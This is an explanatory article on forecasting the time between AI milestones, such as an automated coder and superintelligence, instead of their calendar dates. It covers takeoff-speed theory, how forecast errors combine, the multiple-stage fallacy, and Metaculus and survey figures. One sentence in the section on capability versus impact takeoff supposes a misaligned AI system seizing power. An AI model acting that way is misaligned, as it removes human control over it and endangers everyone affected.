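# Forecasting the gap between AI milestones instead of their calendar dates

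## What does a gap forecast measure?

A gap forecast is an estimate of how long it will take to get from one AI milestone to a later one, for example from an AI that can do all AI research to an AI far more capable than any human. It does not include when the earlier milestone will arrive, which is the subject of a date forecast. Many people who forecast AI progress make both kinds, and they may be more confident in one than in the other.

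In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, published both a date forecast and a gap forecast. The date forecast was for the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap forecast was for the time from AC to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gave a 30% chance that the gap would be less than a year and a 60% chance that it would be less than three years. So Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for AC were about 58 years apart, but Lifland thought ASI would more likely than not follow within three years of AC, whenever AC arrived.

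By November 2026, the doubt had shifted from when AI research would be automated to what would follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that AI able to do the whole of a company's AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Because they expected automated research during 2027, these estimates depend largely on how many months separate the two milestones, even though they are stated for a date. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organisation Forethought took METR's findings as strong evidence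 that full automation of AI research is close, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. On the second point, Davidson wrote, it "could still go either way".

### Terms and units

A milestone is a defined level of AI capability or impact whose arrival date someone could in principle identify. If T₁ is the date of the earlier milestone and T₂ is the date of the later one, a date forecast is a probability distribution over T₁ or T₂ alone, and a gap forecast is a probability distribution over the difference, T₂ − T₁. A gap forecast alone doesn't determine either date, since a two-year gap could separate milestones in 2027 and 2029 or in 2045 and 2047.

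Forecasters usually report a few points of the distribution. The median is the value with half the probability on each side. Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032. A percentile range shows how spread out the forecast is. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range for AC, which holds 80% of the probability, ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

The most discussed gap is the length of takeoff, the period from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Much of the interest comes from people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They care about this gap because a short takeoff would leave them little time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

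Some models measure the distance between milestones in effective compute before they convert it into years. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains that researchers get from better algorithms and architectures. A developer with ten times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

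Suppose two milestones lie a factor of 1,000 apart on this scale. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is three years. Now suppose AI help makes progress twice as fast, which forecasters would call a research speed-up of 2. Each year then brings two tenfold increases instead of one, so the same factor of 1,000 takes eighteen months. Forecasts of the gap therefore depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development.

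Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a weakness of effective compute as a unit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability, because an algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less computation. They also increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

### The ladder of milestones

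Five milestones recur in the forecasts. One, weak AGI, comes from Metaculus, a site where members of the public forecast events. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything. The other four milestones come from the AI Futures Project, which has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower definitions.

| Milestone | In plain words | Working test |
|---|---|---|
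| Weak AGI | One system that passes a fixed list of tests, well short of matching humans at everything | Metaculus's published list |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company | In a present-day company, using 5% of its computing power, AC alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can do all of a leading company's AI research, which makes its human researchers unnecessary | Passes the AC test and, using 1% of the company's computing power, matches the research taste of a staff whose every member is as skilled as its best researcher |
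| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US today |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

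Research taste, which separates SAR from AC, is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A company with AC can carry out experiments far faster, but people still decide which ones are worth the computing power.

These tests are thought experiments. Under the AC test in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Companies are unlikely to face exactly that choice, so observers will have to estimate when AC arrived, even after the fact. The TED-AI test also concerns what a system could do. A system passes if it can do any tenth of the jobs using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power, even if it never takes over an actual job.

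In its test for ASI, the AI Futures Project measures "twice as far" in standard deviations. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median professional, ASI is twelve above. A value that high occurs less than once in 10³² draws from a normal distribution, so no human population contains anyone to compare the system with. The median professional is also hypothetical, defined as the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the threshold would depend on the size and standards of each profession.

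The milestones also change subject between SAR and TED-AI, from AI research to cognitive work in general. The group's model tracks research ability and translates it into general ability, a translation the group calls very rough. A forecast of the gap from SAR to TED-AI depends on that translation, so it is rough too, however good the model of AI research may be.

### From Good to Christiano

The argument that the later gaps might be short goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument supports continued improvement but doesn't establish how long the gaps would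 be, because it holds whether each generation takes a week or twenty years.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the duration the question. Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence and sorted the possibilities by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also offered a simple formula for the pace:

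rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Much of the later modelling is an attempt to find out which case is closer to the truth for AI research.

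In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow on this test if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. In his book, Bostrom classifies a transition that takes several years as moderate rather than slow, so two people can disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" while expecting it to take the same number of years.

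Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report* turns Christiano's test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical series Davidson used, no ratio since the year 1100 exceeds 2.7, and the best candidate for a ratio above 4 is the agricultural revolution. Nobody has to decide when AI became "human-level" to use the ratio, but Davidson concedes that it is abstract and harder to think about than a number of years.

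### Where the gap starts and ends

A gap forecast measures the years between two milestones, so changing either milestone can change the answer. A forecaster might expect AC in 2027, TED-AI in 2029 and ASI in 2030. If "AGI" means AC, the forecast is "AGI in 2027, then a three-year takeoff", but if it means TED-AI, the same beliefs become "AGI in 2029, then a one-year takeoff".

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this happens in practice. In Cotra's view, people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. This is an observation about the debate, and Cotra doesn't count who uses which definition. But the arithmetic is sound, so early dates can go with long gaps even among forecasters who all expect the same course of events. Such a pattern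 is evidence about AI only if differing definitions don't explain it.

Even forecasts from the same group can measure gaps from different milestones. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project measured takeoff from the superhuman coder, an AI that is as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, each matching the company's best coder and working 30 times faster. By December the group's main coding milestone was AC, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. On any given path AC comes no later than the superhuman coder, so a gap that starts at AC is at least as long. To compare its old and new models fairly, the group had to measure both from the superhuman coder.

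What a gap forecast measures also depends on whether it allows for non-technical delays between the milestones. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed things down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that their documentation implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now assume the fastest technically feasible pace, so a one-year gap is the time the technology would need. If a government ordered a two-year halt halfway through, the actual gap could stretch to three years without refuting the forecast.

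### Gaps in capability and gaps in effect

The gaps discussed so far mostly run from one capability to another. Forecasters can also ask how long it takes a capability to change the world outside the computer. Cotra prefers this approach because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague terms, and because it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming the feats it can perform. Cotra looks instead at progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. The forecaster then estimates how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring.

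On the fast view, automated AI research sets off a feedback loop in software that yields vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly advances. The AI then produces, in months, weeks or even days, inventions that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories, because AI must automate the whole chain of production behind its own chips. Physical technology therefore speeds up visibly before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks hold a third view, in which there is no takeoff and automated science makes research modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down.

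Someone who holds this third view can still expect AGI very soon. Cotra thinks that in much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk, both sides give early dates for AGI but disagree widely about when the world will be transformed.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calls the two quantities "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", and describes how either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy for decades, so that its effects arrive slowly even though capabilities advance quickly. Or the delay between invention and adoption might shrink as systems improve, so that effects arrive closer together than the capabilities behind them. In the extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic impact near zero until a misaligned system seizes power, and the whole impact comes at once.

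Physical limits can also make economic impact lag behind AI capabilities. In the growth model that Davidson's report uses, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. An economist who watched only output could miss most of a takeoff in capabilities, and on Cotra's fast view would see little of it until superhuman AI already existed. Davidson accepts that economic signs may lag well behind dangerous capabilities. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capabilities takeoff, but it depends on more factors and is harder to forecast, so the report focuses mainly on capabilities. Its figures for economic impact leave out various possible delays.

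## How do errors add up when one milestone is forecast from another?

A forecaster who has a date for one milestone and a gap to the next can add them to get a date for the later one. If T₁ and T₂ are again the two dates and G is the gap:

T₂ = T₁ + G

In any single course of events, the date of the second milestone (T₂) is the date of the first (T₁) plus the gap between them (G). But forecasters have separate distributions over T₁ and G, and the spread of T₂ also depends on whether early dates tend to come with short gaps or long ones, which neither distribution shows.

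### Adding a gap to a date

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the outcome and the average. Its square is the variance. Let d be the number of years by which T₁ misses its average, and g the number by which G misses its own. Then T₂ misses its average by d + g, and

(d + g)² = d² + g² + 2dg

Averaging over all the possible outcomes gives

Var(T₂) = Var(T₁) + Var(G) + 2Cov(T₁, G)

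The covariance, Cov(T₁, G), is the average of dg. It is positive if late dates tend to go with long gaps and negative if they tend to go with short ones. It equals the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 years for the earlier date and 2 years for the gap.

| Correlation between date and gap | Variance of the later date | Standard deviation of the later date |
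|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 + 4 − 8 = 12 | 3.5 years |
| 0 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 4.5 years |
| +0.5 | 16 + 4 + 8 = 28 | 5.3 years |

If the two errors are uncorrelated, the gap adds only about half a year to the existing four years of uncertainty, because the squares of the uncertainties add and 16 is much larger than 4. So someone who mainly wants to know when ASI will arrive gains little from a better gap forecast. Knowing the gap perfectly would reduce the uncertainty about ASI's arrival from 4.5 years to 4, while halving the uncertainty about the earlier date would reduce it to 2.8.

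At a correlation of −0.5, the later date is more certain than the earlier one. This can happen if something other than the first milestone holds up the second. For example, if ASI needs more chips than the world will have before about 2035, an early AC just means a longer wait for ASI. A positive correlation could arise if AI research is easier or harder than people think, which would move the date and the gap in the same direction. Forecasters disagree about whether the correlation is positive or negative for AI.

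The missing correlation also matters for published forecasts. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), each simulated future has both a date for AC and a gap to ASI. But Lifland then adjusted the results by judgment, moving the median date for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and raising the chance of a gap under three years from 43% to 60%. If date and gap are independent, the adjusted figures give a 50% × 60% = 30% chance that AC arrives by mid-2032 and ASI follows within three years. Without that assumption, they only set limits on this chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the limits for any two events, where the chance of both is at most the smaller of the two probabilities and at least their sum minus one. Leaving aside the chance that AC never arrives, that allows anything from 10% to 50%.

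### Subtracting one date from another

People also go the other way and try to extract a gap from two date forecasts. The formula is then

Var(G) = Var(T₂) + Var(T₁) − 2Cov(T₁, T₂)

In the uncorrelated case from the table, the dates have variances of 20 and 16. Because T₁ is part of T₂, any delay to the first milestone also delays the second, and the dates have a covariance of 16. The variance of the gap is therefore 20 + 16 − 32 = 4, which gives a standard deviation of 2 years. Someone who treats the dates as independent drops the last term and gets a variance of 36, or a standard deviation of 6 years.

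This error is easy to catch. If the average gap is three years and the calculation gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of six years, the later milestone has a 31% chance of coming first. For most pairs on the ladder that order is impossible, since any system that passes the later test also passes the earlier one.

Medians cause trouble even when the dates are properly paired. Imagine three equally likely futures:

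| | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Future B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2030 and 2037, are seven years apart, but the median gap is one year. With averages, the difference between the dates equals the average gap, which is four years here.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour is 2116, "69 years later". The comparison is a fair way to show how much the definition of AGI matters, but 69 years is not necessarily the median gap between the two milestones. The two medians may come from quite different futures, and the way the survey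 framed its questions could alone move an answer by ten to fifteen years.

### Adding up skewed stages

The same problem appears when a forecaster splits a gap into stages and estimates each one. Durations are usually skewed, because a stage with a median of six months can overrun by several years but can't finish more than six months early. Forecasters often model this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve.

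If three independent stages each have a median length of 6 months and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, each has an 80% range of about 1.7 to 22 months. The medians add up to 18 months, but the median of the total is about 24.

No exact formula exists for the distribution of such a sum. A common approximation, the Fenton–Wilkinson method, which *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) describes, replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Each stage has a mean of 6 × e^0.5 = 9.9 months and a variance of 168. The total therefore has a mean of 29.7 and a variance of 504, and the matching lognormal has a median of

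29.7 / √(1 + 504/29.7²) = 23.7 months

*Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) cautions that the method can be quite inaccurate with few terms or a wide spread, especially far from the middle of the distribution. This sum has only three terms, so the approximation needs checking. Integrating the exact sum numerically gives a median of about 23.8 months, so the approximation is accurate enough for the median. The chance that the total is under 18 months is only about one in three.

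All of this assumed independent stages. If one cause makes them all fast or all slow, the medians come closer to adding up, but the range gets wider. The same approximation gives these totals, in months:

| Correlation between stages (log scale) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 21 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 19 | 63 |
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 65 |

The mean is 30 months in every row. With perfect correlation, adding the medians, the 10th percentiles or the 90th percentiles gives the correct result. With any lower correlation, adding the medians gives too short a total, and adding the percentiles gives too wide a range.

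*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the staged model behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for its three stages. These add up to about nine months, but its median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the starting point. The difference comes from simulating the total instead of adding the medians, and is not an error.

The spread in the example is also realistic. In Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland estimated how long AI would take to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as unit tests. His median was 6 months and his 80% range was 0.8 to 45 months, a log standard deviation of about 1.6. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the times for their stages with a positive correlation, because they thought the difficulties of reaching the various capabilities were probably related.

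### Chains of conditional questions

A gap forecast estimates how long the second milestone will take to arrive after the first, assuming the first happens. Often it also assumes that the first happens in a particular way. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow after that. Anyone who adds their gap to a 2032 arrival date is assuming that five more years of chips and research would not change the gap.

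There is also some probability that a milestone never arrives. Suppose the first milestone has a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, the second has an 80% chance of ever following. The second then has a 72% chance of ever arriving. Its overall median is the date by which it has arrived in half of all futures, which is 69% of the futures where it ever arrives. The overall median is therefore later, perhaps much later, than the median among only those futures. In a chain of three steps with a 75% chance each, the last milestone has a 42% chance of ever arriving, so it has no median date, even though each step may have a sensible median of its own.

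AI forecasts can include a real chance of a very long gap between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so they gave at least a 10% probability to a wait of more than seventy years. In some runs of the later AI Futures model, the acceleration dies out and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. A standard deviation is nearly useless for a distribution like that, and it doesn't exist if "never" has any probability. Forecasters should therefore apply the variance formula only to the futures in which both milestones arrive, and report the probability of "never" next to the result.

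How long one stage in a chain takes is also evidence of how long the next will take. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each stage has an 80% chance of being fast, meaning it takes less than six months, and if it is hard, a 20% chance. Overall, each stage has a 50% chance of being fast. If the stages were independent, the chance that three in a row are all fast would be 12.5%. In this example it is 26%, and so is the chance that all three are slow.

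Multiplication still works if the forecaster adjusts each stage's probability for the stages before it, instead of using 50% three times. After one fast stage, research is probably easy, so the chance that the next stage is fast rises to 68%. After two fast stages, it rises to 76%. The chance that all three stages are fast is therefore 50% × 68% × 76%, or 26%.

### The conjunction argument and the reply

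If a milestone needs many things to go right, the chance that all of them do may be small even when each one is likely. This conjunction argument is a serious reason to distrust confident early dates that depend on long chains of events. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although adding details can only make it less probable.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) made one of the most extreme versions of this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated the probability of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They split this target into ten conditional steps and multiplied the probabilities, which gave 0.4%. They attributed the low figure to the demanding target and the number of steps that all have to succeed.

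The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If ten steps give a result of 0.4%, the average probability per step is about 58%. At 80% per step the result would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore change the result by a factor of nearly a hundred.

The steps can also count the same doubt twice. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms in time. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the case for this figure drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong in practice. Later steps then lowered the overall probability again because the algorithms might be too slow to be useful. The critic asked what the 60% was a probability of.

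Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had already named this pattern of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later write-up, breaks the market figure down into roughly 80% for one stage and 90% for the other.

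Yudkowsky's main complaint is that forecasters don't condition properly on the earlier stages. They know they should imagine a world in which Trump has already won four stages, but they keep picturing the candidate they expected to lose. He adds that they overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer middling probabilities, so multiplying across enough stages can make anything look unlikely.

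This list of mistakes is convincing, but it is a much weaker case against the method itself. One election, picked after its surprising result, doesn't show how often staged estimates come out too low. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had called an egregious example, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted people to look at more examples of how the approach had performed before calling it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

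A more recent exchange shows why conditioning is hard even for someone who knows it is necessary. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, criticised a five-stage estimate that put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Its proponent had explicitly conditioned each stage on the ones before. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would produce aligned AI and, if it didn't, a 70% chance that better methods would. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than it looked, which should lower the second figure. Cutting it from 70% to 40% would double the estimated chance of extinction.

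Harms also shows that the trick works in the opposite direction. If we split the next hundred years into single years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance of a catastrophe over the century comes to 63%. But anyone who finds 99% reasonable for 2093 has no real evidence about that year. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes the related point that listing enough alternative routes to an outcome can make it seem likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give the outcome a 65% chance.

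Repeated tests of AI agents on long tasks provide some data on how inaccurate it can be to multiply the success rates of individual steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on chains of up to twenty dependent operations. GPT-5.5 passed individual segments 94.9% of the time, which would imply a 35% success rate for a full chain if failures were independent. It completed 72.7% of full chains. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which didn't recheck every intermediate step. But failures also cluster, because a model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later ones. Milestones in AI research could cluster in the same way, though we can't infer the size of that effect from software tasks.

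Another problem with giving each stage its own deadline and multiplying the probabilities is that this usually understates the chance of reaching the milestone by the overall deadline, because a fast stage can make up for a slow one. In the three-stage example above, the chance that every stage takes less than six months is one in eight, but the chance that all three together take less than eighteen months is about one in three. It is better to add up the durations and see how often the total meets the deadline.

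### Combining a date and a gap by simulation

A simulation, which can be run in a spreadsheet, avoids most of these problems because it adds the gap to the first milestone's date within each imagined future and summarises the results only at the end.

1. Check that both forecasts use the same definition of the first milestone and the same assumptions about regulation, compute and outside shocks.
2. Decide at random whether the first milestone ever arrives. If it doesn't, record "never" for both milestones and go on to the next run.
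3. If it does, draw a random number Z₁ from a standard bell curve and convert it to a date. A value of 0 gives the median date, and 1.28 gives the 90th percentile.
4. Decide at random whether the second milestone ever follows, making this less likely after a late first milestone if that seems right. If it doesn't, record "never" for the second milestone.
5. Otherwise, draw a fresh random number E from the same bell curve, calculate Z₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × E, and convert Z₂ to a gap in the same way. Here ρ is the correlation between date and gap on the bell-curve scale.
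6. Add the gap to the date, and store all three values together.
7. After 100,000 runs, sort the later dates, with every "never" at the end, and read off the percentiles.
8. Repeat with ρ at −0.5, 0 and +0.5. If the answer changes a lot, report the range.

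## What have crowds and surveyed experts said about the gap?

Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated the gap between AI milestones directly in two questions, and AI researchers have answered similar questions in several surveys. Typical answers range from about two years to about thirty, partly because the questions use different milestones for the start and end of the gap.

### The two Metaculus questions

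Both Metaculus questions ask for a number of months, counted from weak AGI. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Metaculus user casens (2021) asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. An AI counts as superintelligent if it can do anything that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. This includes Nobel-level science, AI design, psychotherapy, cooking and professional sport. The AI may design separate systems for different tasks, such as one robot for football and another for surgery. An AI that lacks a skill still qualifies if it can acquire it in under seven days.

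The Metaculus system only has to match the best humans, while the AI Futures Project's ASI has to far exceed them. But the Metaculus system also has to match them at physical tasks, so either could come first.

In July 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median gap of 28.1 months. The 25th percentile was 8.45 months and the 75th was 117 months, or nearly ten years. A year earlier, when the median was 29.9 months, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 12% chance of a gap longer than fifty years and about a 1% chance of a gap shorter than a day. Someone who expects a fifty-year gap is unlikely to see that forecast scored, so they have less incentive than usual to get it right.

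The other question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent oracle will arrive. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that answers questions but doesn't act in the world. In late October 2025, the median of 240 forecasters was 22.4 months, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 5 to 159 months. The median for casens' question was 32.6 months at the time, so the crowd expected a shorter wait for the oracle, which makes sense if answering questions is the easier task.

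### Has weak AGI already arrived?

The milestone that starts both gaps has its own forecasting question. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that passes four tests. It must pass for human in a basic Turing test, work out what pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to (the Winograd Schema Challenge), do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s.

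In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four requirements as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The question requires one system that does everything, and his list combines three models, but that matters little now because newer models can do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 could. The question was still open in July 2026, when the median forecast was September 2027, with a quarter of the probability before late September 2026 and a quarter after the start of November 2029.

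Suppose someone had demonstrated a qualifying system in February 2026. Adding 28 months would put superintelligence in June 2028, while adding 28 months to the crowd's median date for weak AGI puts it in January 2030. But AI would have been equally advanced in both cases, and only the date of a video game test would have differed. It makes more sense to keep the superintelligence forecast fixed and shorten the gap by a month for every month the announcement is late. The date of weak AGI and the gap are then negatively correlated because of how the question is worded, not because of how AI research works.

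It also makes the 28 months hard to interpret. Two forecasters who agree about everything else should give quite different gaps if one thinks a system will pass the Atari test next month and the other thinks nobody will bother to run the test until 2030.

### Do the Metaculus medians agree?

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system". This system has to pass a long Turing test with interrogators who are trying to expose it, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A superintelligence as casens defines it could do all of that, so it shouldn't arrive before general AI, and the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence should be at least as long as the gap from weak AGI to general AI.

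Here are the medians from Anthony's question and the two related ones in October 2025, next to those that Metaculus showed in July 2026:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Time between these two medians | 68 months | 38 months |
| Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 months | 28.1 months |
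| Weak AGI median plus this gap | July 2030 | January 2030 |

In July 2026 this simple addition put superintelligence ten months before general AI. The October 2025 figures put it almost three years before.

One possible reason is that different people answered each question. By July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters had answered the weak AGI question and about 1,900 the general AI question, but only 357 had answered the gap question. Those who chose to forecast the arrival of superintelligence may well be people who expect it soon after AGI. Comparing the forecasts of people who answered all three questions would test this.

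Another possible explanation is the robot requirement. Someone who expects software to advance much faster than hardware could put general AI quite late just because of the model car task. But this explanation works only if people answering the gap question ignored its wording, since professional football and cooking need robots too. Perhaps many did, and pictured a superintelligence that only thinks. Someone who took the wording seriously and expected a superintelligence to solve robotics within a week would expect both milestones to arrive together, not general AI to arrive later.

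There may also be no mistake, because the median gap doesn't have to equal the difference between the median dates. A consistent forecaster could hold all three July medians if they expected a longer wait after an early weak AGI. But the mismatch does suggest that the 28-month median could easily have been 38 months with a different group or a more careful reading. That error is modest compared with the middle half of the forecast, which runs from eight months to almost ten years.

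The oracle question allows a stricter check that needs no subtraction. If an oracle is the easier target, it can't arrive after superintelligence, so each percentile of the wait for an oracle should be no longer than the same percentile of the wait for superintelligence. In late October 2025 the medians met this condition, at 22 months for the oracle and 33 for superintelligence, but the 75th percentiles didn't, at 159 and 135 months. With 240 forecasters on one question and 332 on the other, the most likely explanation is again that different people answered the two questions. The oracle's 75th percentile is also unstable, since in March 2025 Metaculus had it at 98 months with only seven fewer forecasters.

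On Metaculus, 35 people have forecast annual growth in world output five years after AGI. Their median is 7.4%, and the middle half of forecasts runs from 3.4% to 11.6%. That is far above today's rate but well short of the 19% that even Christiano's slow takeoff requires. If superintelligence follows weak AGI within about 28 months, it should have existed for some years by then. Either the forecasters expect superintelligence to add surprisingly little to measured output in its first years, which is possible if regulation or physical limits hold it back, or these 35 people don't share the views of the 357 who answered the other question.

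### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In a survey, a known group of people is asked all the questions. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of it, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

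The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The groups differed a great deal:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Rough median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% | 25 years |
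| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 12 years |

The last column shows the median of a lognormal curve drawn through each group's two survey answers, so it depends on the assumed shape and gives no probability to superintelligence never arriving. Still, it shows how much the result depends on who responds. Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses and expected by far the shortest gap. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence was as likely as not to take more than thirty years. Müller and Bostrom point out that the first two groups had attended conferences they organised, which helps explain why those groups responded at much higher rates.

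Respondents disagreed a lot, which is easy to miss in the pooled figures. The mean answer for two years was 19%, nearly double the median, so a minority gave a fast takeoff a high probability. For thirty years the mean was 62%, well below the median, because another minority thought superintelligence was unlikely even then.

The respondents also had a different kind of AI in mind. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's models. How fast a system can improve itself depends on how it works, so their estimates are weak evidence about language models that write code and run experiments.

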